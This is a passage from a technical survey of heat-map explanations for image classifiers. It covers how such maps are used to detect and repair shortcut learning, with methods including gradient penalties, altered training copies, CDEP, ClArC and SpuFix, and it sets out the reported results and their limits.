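where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two sets of maps have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. Because the trained classifiers rarely came close enough to this limit, Cardozo and colleagues report their accuracy instead and call it the Explainer Divergence Score. Guessing scores 0.5.

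For each artefact (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. The second classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30. With Integrated Gradients, the score was 0.72 to 0.83 on dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, and 0.99 to 1.00 on 3dshapes, a set of rendered objects.

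On 3dshapes, the score stayed at 0.98 or higher even for artefact-free images from an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person. They conclude that heat maps contain a lot of information about shortcuts, often in a form that people can't perceive.

That conclusion is compatible with the user study, which measured what people noticed. It also gives an engineer little practical help, because the second classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same artefact. Anyone who can train those networks already knows what to look for and can test for it by adding the artefact to a few images. The near-perfect scores may also reflect some general difference between the two kinds of network, such as noisier gradients. Training the classifier on networks that rely on squares and testing it on networks that rely on stripes would show whether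 it can detect an unfamiliar shortcut.

### Maps compared with other help

A map that helps people may still be a poor choice if something simpler helps them more. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) measured how well people classified images with an AI system's help. It used ImageNet photographs and a harder set of dog breeds, and some of the images were adversarial. Overall, attribution maps helped no more than showing people the most similar training images. On the dog breeds, people who worked with the AI and saw maps did worse than the AI alone.

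People can find errors and still lower overall accuracy if they overrule correct predictions. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. If a person corrects 10 of its 20 errors but rejects 15 of its 80 correct answers, only 75 of the final labels are right. An explanation that made the person more sceptical of every prediction could therefore expose more errors while lowering overall accuracy. A study of debugging has to count both the errors people correct and the correct predictions they reject.

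Similar training images can also suggest causes of an error that a map of the test image can't show. For the chinchilla that a network labelled a hamster, the similar images would probably include hamsters but no chinchillas, which would suggest that the chinchilla class is missing.

Nguyen and colleagues found that automatic scores for heat maps correlated poorly with how well people and the AI performed together. The method with the best overlap or deletion score may therefore not be the most useful to an engineer.

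The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study that measured the effect of the map separately from that of the prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, and finally with a prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and amounts to about 7 more correct readings out of 875 if every surgeon read every scan. It could also have come from practice, because the surgeons always saw the map last.

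### Clinicians with a biased model

Recent regulatory guidance in medicine has called for explanations to reduce the harm from model errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations have this effect. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from written case descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model deliberately given a systematic bias.

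The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% when they used the standard model with its image-based explanations. With the biased model, their accuracy fell substantially. The explanations did not help them recover it, even though they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

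The random assignment and comparison group make this stronger evidence than the husky experiment. The maps did reveal the bias, so the failure lay in how the clinicians used them. To use such a map, a clinician has to notice that it highlights bone, recognise that bone density is irrelevant to the diagnosis, discount the prediction, and then make the diagnosis without the model's help.

A clinician has to decide about one patient at a time, whereas an engineer can compare hundreds of maps and might notice that the bones stand out mainly in older patients. The trial didn't test that kind of search, so it is stronger evidence against using maps to safeguard individual decisions than against using them for debugging.

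### When people like a map

Many user studies measure whether participants find an explanation clear or convincing. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps. The maps came from ordinary networks, networks trained to resist adversarial noise, and networks that combined this training with a step that smooths the feature maps. The students saw 20 images, half of clothing and half of everyday objects, with one map from each kind of network.

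Participants rated two statements from 1 to 5. One was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." The table shows the average ratings beside each network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Network | Sufficient information | Trust | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
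| Adversarially trained and smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students least trusted the maps from the networks that made the fewest errors on ordinary images. The other networks resist adversarial noise much better, but the students could not tell that from the ratings task either. In their comments, they praised maps that matched the object and had little noise. These qualities suggest that a map is plausible, but not necessarily that it is faithful.

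Bhusal and colleagues studied how people perceive the maps, and their results are useful for that purpose. But they did not ask participants to find or explain wrong predictions, so the ratings can't show whether smoother maps make debugging easier.

Other studies in the medical review have the same limitation. In one survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. In another study, 118 participants without medical expertise saw LIME maps, LRP maps or counterfactual images, which are pictures altered to change the model's prediction. The counterfactual images did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. High trust is desirable only when the prediction is right, and the clinicians who followed the biased model would have been better off trusting it less.

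### Improving a model by hand

The most direct way to measure a repair is to let people change a model and then test it on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a text classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94.0% of its own test posts but only 57.3% of new web pages about religion. It had learned shortcuts such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost always in the "Atheism" class.

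Crowd workers without training in machine learning looked at LIME explanations of ten posts and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten people took part in the first round, and five new people reviewed each resulting classifier in each of the next two rounds, which produced 250 final classifiers. Accuracy on new web pages improved, and each chain of three workers took just under 11 minutes in total.

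The workers never saw the web pages, so they could not tailor their choices to the test. But the experiment compared two ways of selecting posts to explain, and nobody tried to clean the classifier without explanations. People who read the posts alone might also have deleted "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants did not notice the serious problems in this dataset even after looking at many mistakes. That makes it more likely that the explanations caused the improvement, but those participants were a different group doing a different task, so they cannot serve as a control group.

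The repair was easy because each word is a separate input, so deleting "Posting" removes it from every document and leaves the other words intact. Snow is harder to remove from photographs because it covers different pixels in each one, and painting it out leaves a hole that may itself become a cue. An engineer who correctly concludes from a LIME map that the network relies on snow still needs another way to stop it from doing so.

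## Retraining a classifier to ignore a highlighted region

A person can look at the heat map, mark the region that should not count, and retrain the network with a penalty on any importance it gives to that region. Alternatively, they can add copies of the image to the training data with the region filled with something else. The penalty's results are harder to check because it trains the network to produce a heat map that looks right.

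### The penalty term by term

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised plain gradients. For each training image n, a mask A(n, d) is 1 at every pixel d that should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. Training minimises

loss = Σ −y(n, k) × log p(n, k) + λ1 Σ (A(n, d) × g(n, d))² + λ2 Σ θ(i)².

The first term is the ordinary classification error, summed over images n and classes k. The value y(n, k) is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, so only the probability p of the labelled class affects it. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3.

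The second term is the penalty on the map. In it, g(n, d) is the gradient of Σ log p(n, k), summed over the classes, with respect to pixel d. Multiplying by the mask leaves only the gradients at the marked pixels. These are squared, so halving a marked pixel's gradient cuts its penalty to a quarter. The third term keeps the network's weights θ(i) small and does not depend on the map.

Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients in the relevant region. Those gradients are often small when the network assigns a high probability to its prediction, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

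The strength of the penalty, λ1, is hard to choose. Engineers normally pick such settings by accuracy on validation images, but here those images contain the same shortcut, so a network that still uses it may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms of the loss are about equal in size. If λ1 is much too high, the network does no better than guessing.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe a version that replaces the second term with a penalty on Grad-CAM values:

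penalty = λ1 Σ (M(n, i, j) × map(n, i, j))²,

where M(n, i, j) is 1 for the marked cells of the grid. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, use a slightly different form that penalises the gradients at the last convolutional layer without multiplying them by the feature maps. In a pooled network, that form can't single out a region, because the gradients are equal in every cell and the penalty would weaken a channel everywhere.

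LIME is too slow for this kind of training. Ross and colleagues needed 1.54 seconds per LIME explanation on small pictures of digits, compared with 0.000045 seconds for a gradient. At that speed, LIME would take about 26 hours for a single pass through 60,000 training images.

### Copies with the region replaced

Explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting proposed in 2019, uses LIME only to find the region. The program selects an image and shows a user the classifier's prediction and the LIME map. The user corrects the label if necessary and marks any superpixels that should not have affected the prediction. The program then makes several copies of the image with the same label but different content in the marked superpixels, adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier. This works for any classifier because the training doesn't use the map.

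A linear classifier shows why the copies help. Suppose its score is w(1) × animal + w(2) × tag + b. If two copies differ only in the tag and training pushes both towards the same score, w(2) has to move towards zero.

Schramowski and colleagues list three ways to fill the region: random values, a fixed alternative, or the content of the same region in other images of the same class. The last option is risky because, if nearly all horse photographs have a copyright tag in the corner, a corner taken from another one will probably contain the tag too.

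They also ask the user for marks only when the prediction is right and the map looks wrong. When the prediction is wrong, the user just corrects the label, and the researchers leave the use of the maps for these cases to future work. The method was therefore designed to find shortcuts behind correct answers, although the repair should also prevent the errors those shortcuts cause.

### Planted squares

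Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on handwritten digits. They put a grey square in a random corner of each image, with a shade that encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their small network reached 96% accuracy on ordinary test digits but only 55% on the test images with squares. After they penalised gradients inside the squares, accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

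The researchers measured this success by accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer worked, which is strong evidence of a repair. The masks required no manual work because the program that drew the squares already had their positions. To estimate the effort real masks would take, the researchers used tiny artificial images that a network could classify by either of two rules. Switching the network from one rule to the other took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the data. If every batch of training images included some masked ones, 50 masks were enough.

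They also corrected the digit network without human annotations. They trained one network, then trained another with a penalty on gradients in the places where the first network's had been largest. One round restored the accuracy, but by the last round the networks were partly relying on the squares again, so someone still has to choose among the resulting networks.

Schramowski and colleagues ran a similar test on pictures of clothing and compared the gradient penalty with training on altered copies of the images. Without correction, test accuracy was 48%. Adding one copy of each training image, with random pixels in place of the square, raised it to 82%, and adding three or five copies raised it to 85%. The gradient penalty also raised it to 85%. They simulated a perfect annotator, so the comparison doesn't include the mistakes human annotators would make.

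### Diseased leaves on agar

In their plant experiment, Schramowski and colleagues studied a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. They photographed 2,410 samples of sugar beet leaf, 504 healthy and 1,906 from plants infected with a leaf-spot fungus. Each leaf disc lay on agar, a nutrient jelly, and a hyperspectral camera recorded many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. A network separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 99%. This looked suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

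Grad-CAM maps highlighted the leaf in healthy samples and the agar in infected ones. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. A plant biologist decided that the classifier should never rely on the background, so the mask covered everything except the leaf. This required one decision from the biologist and a leaf outline for every image.

After retraining with the penalty, the maps highlighted only leaf tissue, often the disease spots. The researchers had chosen the penalty's strength by looking at the maps, so the improved maps are not independent evidence. They had no images without the confounding agar, so they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform fill.

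| Background of the test images | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

Both fills remove the information in the agar, but retraining raised accuracy by 6 points with the first fill and 32 with the second. The original network scored 81% with the first fill, so it had learned something from the leaves. It fell to 50%, which is chance level, with the second, probably in large part because that fill was unfamiliar. The 6-point gain is therefore the safer estimate of how much retraining helped. The retrained network also lost 8 to 13 points when its background changed. It may still have used the agar a little, or the fill itself may have caused errors. Testing it on photographs of healthy and infected leaves on fresh agar would distinguish these explanations.

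The same repair failed on ordinary colour versions of the images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000 on a VGG-16, and none gave acceptable maps in all five training runs. They suggest that the leaf's visible colours contain too little evidence of the disease, which would leave the network little else to learn from when the penalty discourages the shortcut.

They also retrained a VGG-16 on five PASCAL classes to ignore the copyright tag on horse photographs, using the tag's location as the mask. The gradient maps stopped highlighting the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some horse photographs in the test set had tags, so accuracy may have fallen because the network no longer used them. The penalty may also have damaged the network's other features. Measuring accuracy on photographs with the tags erased would have shown which explanation was correct.

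### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, of which 2,282 were malignant. About half of the benign photographs showed a colourful patch beside the lesion, and none of the malignant ones did. A network could therefore learn that a patch means "benign".

Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) splits the class scores, layer by layer, into a part that comes from the marked region and a part that comes from everything else. A penalty pushes the marked region's part towards zero. To mark the regions, a program divided each image into superpixels with SLIC and selected those whose colour differed strongly from light skin. This saved people from drawing masks by hand, but the rule would have to be changed for photographs of darker skin.

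The researchers trained only the last layers of a VGG-16 and averaged three runs. The table gives results on test images without patches. The F1 score combines the share of malignant lesions that the network flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Training | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| All images, no penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Images with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
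| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP did best, but it beat leaving out the patch images by only 0.01 in AUROC and 0.02 in F1. Although leaving them out discards roughly 9,700 benign photographs, it requires only a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains a patch. Leaving out the patch images is worth trying first when enough images remain.

The low scores for the gradient penalty are weak evidence against it. The method needs so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

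The test also provides little evidence about whether the network still relies on the patches. A network could rank patch-free images well and still call any lesion with a patch benign. Including the images with patches doesn't help, because the shortcut gives the right answer in those images. The dangerous case is a malignant lesion with a patch, which the dataset doesn't contain. Pasting patches onto photographs of malignant lesions and counting how many the network then classifies as benign would test the repair directly.

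Rieger and colleagues also show Grad-CAM maps in which the patches receive less importance after CDEP. The penalty used a different attribution method, so these maps are better evidence than an improvement in the penalised map would be, though they are selected examples.

In another experiment, the researchers gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in testing. They used CDEP to penalise the contribution of single pixels, which can show colour but not shape. Accuracy was 0.2% with ordinary training and 31.0% with CDEP, compared with 10% for guessing. CDEP therefore partly corrected a shortcut that no mask around a region could have isolated.

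### Six methods on the same data

Friedrich and colleagues compared six repair methods and measured both accuracy and maps. Their wrong-reason score is the percentage of the shortcut's area that a map highlights above a threshold:

score = (highlighted cells inside the mask) / (all cells inside the mask).

The table shows their results, in percentages, on images of clothing with planted squares and on images of skin lesions. Their skin test set excludes photographs with patches.

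| Method | Accuracy, clothing | Grad-CAM score, clothing | Accuracy, skin | Grad-CAM score, skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.3 | 34.8 | 88.4 | 35.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 89.4 | 24.2 | 88.1 | 27.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 78.6 | 4.6 | 88.4 | 0.9 |
| Influence-function penalty | 87.6 | 16.0 | 80.3 | 28.5 |
| CDEP | 76.7 | 39.1 | 87.9 | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM reward | 58.2 | 27.8 | 87.7 | 22.0 |
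| Altered copies | 87.7 | 24.4 | 87.5 | 36.6 |

A network trained on clothing without squares reached 89.1%, so the gradient penalty recovered all of the lost accuracy. An engineer choosing by Grad-CAM maps would have picked the Grad-CAM penalty, which nearly removed the squares from the maps but recovered only about two thirds of the lost accuracy. CDEP raised accuracy by 18 points even though its Grad-CAM maps got slightly worse. The Grad-CAM reward, which trains the map to cover the object, improved the maps but did not change accuracy.

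On the skin images, the Grad-CAM penalty reduced the wrong-reason score from 35.2 to 0.9, and accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues interpret the lower score as an improvement in the explanations. But the same network's LIME maps still scored 34.7, down from 63.6. The two attribution methods therefore give different estimates of how much of the shortcut is left, and testing on patch-free images can't show which is right.

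After the researchers retrained the network with a gradient penalty on the patches, one Grad-CAM map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, suggesting a shortcut they had not suspected. Penalizing one region doesn't make the network use the lesion, so the engineer has to generate new maps after each repair.

To check whether the masks mattered, the researchers also supplied useless ones that covered neither the square nor the object. On the digits, CDEP gained 17.8 points with useless masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so almost all of its benefit there came from something other than the person's feedback, perhaps a general restraint on the network. The gradient penalty gained 3.3 points with useless masks and 19.9 with correct ones, so most of its benefit did depend on the feedback. Rieger and colleagues did not make this comparison for skin lesions, where CDEP's gain was much smaller.

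The gradient penalty worked nearly as well with masks that covered only half of the square as with complete ones. Half masks were much less effective for altered copies, which still contained the other half of the square. The gradient penalty also needed only a few dozen masks to stop the classifier from relying on the squares, while altered copies needed considerably more. These results may not carry over to real photographs, where a shortcut varies more from image to image.

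### How a map can improve without a repair

A penalty can correct the map without correcting the misclassification, as the invented wolf network shows. The network classified a husky in snow as a wolf, with scores of 1.25 and 0.6. The table compares it with three altered versions. The last column is the square of the wolf map's snow cell, which a Grad-CAM penalty would reduce. As before, the map values omit the factor 1/N.

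| Network | Wolf score | Husky score | Snow cell | Animal cell | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.25 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Snow weight for "wolf" lowered from 1 to 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Snow signal moved into the animal's cell | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Snow counts against "husky" instead | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the snow weight corrects the misclassification, and the network now labels the image "husky". But the snow cell in the heat map is still 80% as bright as the animal cell, which might lead an engineer to reject the repaired network.

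In the next version, the value 4 in the snow channel has moved from the top-left cell to the bottom-right cell, where the animal is. The channel's average is unchanged, so the scores stay the same. The map now marks only the animal, but the network still classifies the image as "wolf" because of the snow. This can happen in real networks because each cell's value also depends on the area around its patch.

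The last version gives snow a weight of 0 for "wolf" and −1 for "husky". The gap between the scores is still 0.65, so the softmax probabilities are the same as in the original network. Because Grad-CAM drops negative values, neither map shows any snow.

Training can favour these false repairs. Suppose every wolf in the training data stands in snow, and one of these photographs produces the same channel values as the husky. The real repair raises the classification error on that photograph from 0.42 to 0.77, because the network has lost evidence that led it to the right label. Both false repairs leave the error at 0.42 and have a lower penalty. Training favours the real repair only if the network also learns to recognise wolves in some other way.

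Painting out the snow in the husky photograph reveals both false repairs. If this reduces only the snow channel to zero, the scores become 0.25 for "wolf" and 0.6 for "husky" in every version of the network. The prediction therefore changes in the falsely repaired networks but not in the correctly repaired one. The engineer has to edit the photograph itself, because deleting the snow cell from the feature map would have no effect once the signal has moved out of that cell.

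Training on altered copies applies the same test during training. A wolf photograph with its snow replaced would also score 0.25 for "wolf" and 0.6 for "husky", and the classification term penalizes that error. To reduce the penalty, the network has to use features of the animal.

A penalty on pixel gradients blocks both of these false repairs, since changing the snow pixels would still change the probabilities. However, the penalty would be low for a network that responds strongly to the presence of a patch but hardly at all to slight changes in its colour.

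### Maps changed on purpose

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that large networks have this freedom too. They retrained ImageNet networks to keep their predictions but change their maps. One version added the following penalty to the classification error:

penalty = λ × average of (map − target)²,

where the target was a picture that marked only the frame of the image. The Grad-CAM reward tested by Friedrich and colleagues has the same form, with the object's outline as the target. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a target that corrects the network from one that disguises it.

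In a ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM map moved close enough to the frame to count as fooled in 97.3% of 10,000 validation images, while accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%. In another test, the researchers combined pictures of elephants and fire engines and trained a ResNet-50 to swap the two classes' maps. The swap met their criterion for success in 76.0% of the images for elephants and 87.5% for fire engines, and the network's ImageNet accuracy was 75.9%. The swap almost never worked in a DenseNet-121.

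Retraining might also have changed which regions the networks used, in which case the new maps could have been faithful. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet-121 that they had retrained to lower the map where it had been brightest. When they disturbed parts of each image in the order given by the original map, the predictions of the original and manipulated networks weakened almost identically. Using the order given by the manipulated map weakened predictions less than using a random order. The manipulated network was therefore still using the old regions, even though its new map no longer highlighted them.

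These researchers set out to mislead, so their success rates don't measure how often an honest attempt at repair goes wrong in the same way. Their results do show that a classifier can produce a clean map and keep nearly the same accuracy without having been repaired. Checking a second attribution method helps only sometimes. When the researchers moved VGG-19's Grad-CAM maps to the frame, the manipulation never succeeded on its gradient maps, but on DenseNet-121's gradient maps it succeeded in 92.1% of images.

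### Results from 2025 and 2026

Because an unreliable heat map is a poor training signal, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts while also requiring its explanations to be robust. They report 20% fewer misclassifications in testing than with the best earlier methods. If this is a relative reduction, an error rate of 10% would fall to 8%. The drop in errors suggests that better-designed penalties can change predictions as well as maps.

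Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested heat maps and model behaviour separately. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a particular type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then retrained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using the outline of each garment as the mask. These outlines took no extra work, but on real photographs a person or program would have to trace every object.

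Penalties on gradient maps increased the share of the maps' total that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies that showed only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. None of the methods produced a notable gain without a planted shortcut.

These gains are probably overestimated, because for each method the researchers chose the strength that gave the highest accuracy on the images with random shortcuts, then reported accuracy on the same images. An engineer who doesn't have such images can't choose the strength this way.

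Dembinsky and colleagues also gave the networks images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut, and computed

preference = accuracy on the garment alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone.

This test does not need a heat map to measure what a network can use. Training on copies that showed only the garment shifted the network's preference towards the garment most reliably when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. Penalties on the heat maps had smaller and less consistent effects.

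In one case, the researchers combined all their methods to stop the classifier relying on a square that matched the label in 95% of images. Accuracy, preference and the maps all improved, but the maps became less faithful in a test that disturbed the highlighted pixels. The researchers attribute this to training having moved the maps towards the garment more than it moved the network. An engineer could see a real improvement in accuracy and still be misled about how much the network relied on the square.

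A repair can also lower accuracy on images where the shortcut still works. Several of the methods that helped on images with random shortcuts lowered accuracy on images with the original shortcuts. This loss is expected if the network has stopped using the shortcut, so an engineer who compares networks only on test images with the original shortcuts may discard the better one.

The garment-only copies helped less with the colour cast, because cutting out the background leaves the cast on the garment. For a shortcut like this, the engineer can instead train on copies in which the colour of the whole image varies independently of the label. The engineer needs to know the cause to do this, but doesn't need a mask.

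## Removing a learned artefact from the model's features

A network can satisfy a penalty on its heat maps and still keep its shortcut, so some researchers change the values inside the network instead. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) give this weakness as a reason for their approach, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They use heat maps to find images that contain an artefact, work out from those images how the network represents it, and then remove that representation or make it uninformative. They made their maps with LRP and say that other attribution methods would also work, but they did not test Grad-CAM or LIME.

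### Sorting heat maps into clusters

The search for artefacts uses SpRAy, which exposed the padding around the aeroplane photographs. The program starts by measuring how similar the maps of one class are. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula:

similarity(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² / (2σ²)),

where d(i, j) is the distance between maps i and j, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The program keeps only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours. It then describes each map by a few numbers, chosen so that maps end up close together if a chain of similar maps connects them. An ordinary clustering algorithm divides the result into groups.

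A person still has to inspect the unusual clusters for something their images share. To decide where to look first among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Anders and colleagues gave each class a separability score, which is high when its clusters are compact and far apart. When they applied this to a VGG-16, the class "laptop" stood out because it had a large cluster of nearly identical pictures. One cluster in "garbage truck" contained images with the same watermark, and one in "stole" (a kind of shawl) contained shop mannequins whose heads were highlighted.

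The researchers checked the ranking by hand on the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of a likely shortcut. In the other two groups, the score was little better than guessing, and some of the lowest-ranked classes contained likely shortcuts. A distinct cluster can also be harmless. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters showed good examples of swimming trunks, and only the third, which showed bare male torsos, suggested a shortcut.

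In a test by Anders and colleagues, clustering the heat maps missed a colour artefact that often misled one network and flagged another that had comparatively little effect. For each digit from 0 to 9, they coloured 20% of that digit's training images and trained a separate network. The network for the digit 8 often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but its heat maps did not form separate clusters. The heat maps for the digit 1 separated clearly, although that network was comparatively hard to mislead with colour.

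### Estimating and removing a direction

The clusters provide two sets of images from the same class, one with the artefact and one without. The rest of the repair does not need a heat map. At a chosen layer, the network represents each image as a list of numbers h, which can be treated as a point in space. A linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets of points. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the artefact direction v. TCAV uses the same kind of direction to represent concepts.

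Both sets should come from the same class. If all the images with a sticking plaster showed moles and all the images without one showed melanomas, v would also capture the difference between moles and melanomas. Delzer and Bender prefer a newer estimate that is less sensitive to noise. For an artefact that is either present or absent, this estimate amounts to the average of the marked points minus the average of the clean ones.

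ClArC has two versions. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to training examples from all classes and fine-tunes the network, so that the artefact no longer predicts the label. It can paste the artefact into the images or add it to the values at one layer. The projective version, P-ClArC, needs no retraining. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces h with

h' = h − v(v · (h − m)),

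where m is the mean of the clean images. The product v · (h − m) measures how far an image lies from the clean mean in the artefact direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

Suppose the first number in each vector measures a sticking plaster, the second measures signs of cancer, and the network classifies an image as benign whenever the first is larger. An image of a malignant lesion with a plaster has h = (3, 1). With v = (1, 0) and m = (0.5, 1), the difference h − m is (2.5, 0) and its dot product with v is 2.5, so h' = h − 2.5v = (0.5, 1). The table shows how this change affects the image's classification.

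| Direction removed | Resulting values | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | Benign |
| (1, 0), the plaster alone | (0.5, 1) | Malignant |
| (0.8, 0.6), the plaster mixed with signs of cancer | (1.4, −0.2) | Benign |

In the last row, v also carries useful information. The projection removes too little of the plaster and wipes out the evidence of cancer, so the error remains. It also changes clean images, moving one at (0.5, 2) to (0.02, 1.64).

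One of the ImageNet artefacts was rounded image corners in the "stole" class. All the "stole" images with these corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the examples could not separate the corners from the person or the stole. When Anders and colleagues applied the projection at a late layer, the LRP maps showed less weight on the stole and more on the corners.

P-ClArC removes a direction for every class, so removing even a precise direction can do harm. Water, for example, may be a shortcut for one class and legitimate evidence for another. Delzer and Bender warn that an engineer who fine-tunes the network after the projection must freeze the layers before it, or the network may learn to represent the artefact in a new direction.

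### Effects on ImageNet, skin lesions and faces

The most convincing ImageNet results come from tests on photographs with artefacts pasted in. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 networks on 100 classes with A-ClArC and compared them with networks given the same extra training without added artefacts. They then pasted each artefact into every validation image. With the cutting pattern from the "jigsaw puzzle" class, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the A-ClArC network still classified about half the images correctly. A-ClArC also clearly helped with Chinese characters from the "carton" class. Accuracy on the original images did not visibly decline.

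The watermark from "garbage truck" gave a different result. LRP highlighted it strongly, and A-ClArC consistently reduced the highlight, but pasting the watermark into other images hardly affected either network. The watermark may have contributed to the class score, but too little to change many predictions. An engineer looking only at the maps would have concluded that A-ClArC had fixed an important fault.

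To test P-ClArC on ImageNet, the researchers added the direction v to the network's internal values instead of editing photographs. They divided each image's class scores by its largest absolute score. Adding the mannequin direction at an early layer lowered the average score of the true class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. The projection brought these averages back to 0.87 and 0.11.

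This recovery is weak evidence of a repair. The projection gives the same h' for h and for h plus any multiple of v, so it undoes the addition whether or not v represents a mannequin. Anders and colleagues recognise this and use LRP maps to check what v represents. In an A-ClArC experiment on the class "ocarina", the repaired network did far better than the comparison network when the researchers added v, but its maps still partly highlighted the coloured pattern that v was supposed to represent.

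They tested P-ClArC in the same way on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which colourful plasters appear only beside benign moles. Adding the plaster direction at a late layer lowered the average probability of the true class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised the average probability of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. After the projection, the probabilities were about 0.96 and 0.52. The true class starts so high because these figures come mostly from training images. The network's accuracy on held-out images was 82.15%.

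After the projection, the LRP maps for three photographs of moles with plasters showed less weight on the plasters and more on the moles. When applied at an earlier layer, the projection sometimes reduced the weight on the mole too. As in the CDEP experiment, there were no photographs of malignant lesions with plasters to test the repair on.

Removing an artefact can also introduce errors. Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to classify faces as male or female and tried to remove its reliance on shirt collars. They chose the example images by hand rather than with heat maps, and all of them showed men. The resulting direction also captured uncovered ears. In photographs of women, the projection did not reliably suppress collars, and it treated a pearl necklace as one. At a late layer, it corrected 3.1% of the errors on women but turned 0.9% of the correct answers into errors. If the network's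 overall accuracy of 94% also held for women, the projection would correct about 2 errors and introduce about 8 per 1,000 photographs.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports similar damage on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. P-ClArC narrowed the gap in accuracy between images with and without a planted artefact, but lowered accuracy on clean images to a level the paper calls unacceptable. A-ClArC also reduced accuracy on both kinds of image. The paper proposes a competing method, so its comparison may understate how well ClArC can perform.

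### Correcting one class or one feature

SpuFix avoids one drawback of the projection by changing only the score of the affected class. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, start with the values that feed a network's last layer and multiply them by the weights for one class. They then use principal component analysis to find the main ways in which these products vary across the class's training images. This divides the class score into a constant and a contribution α(l) from each component l. SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the components that a person has marked as spurious:

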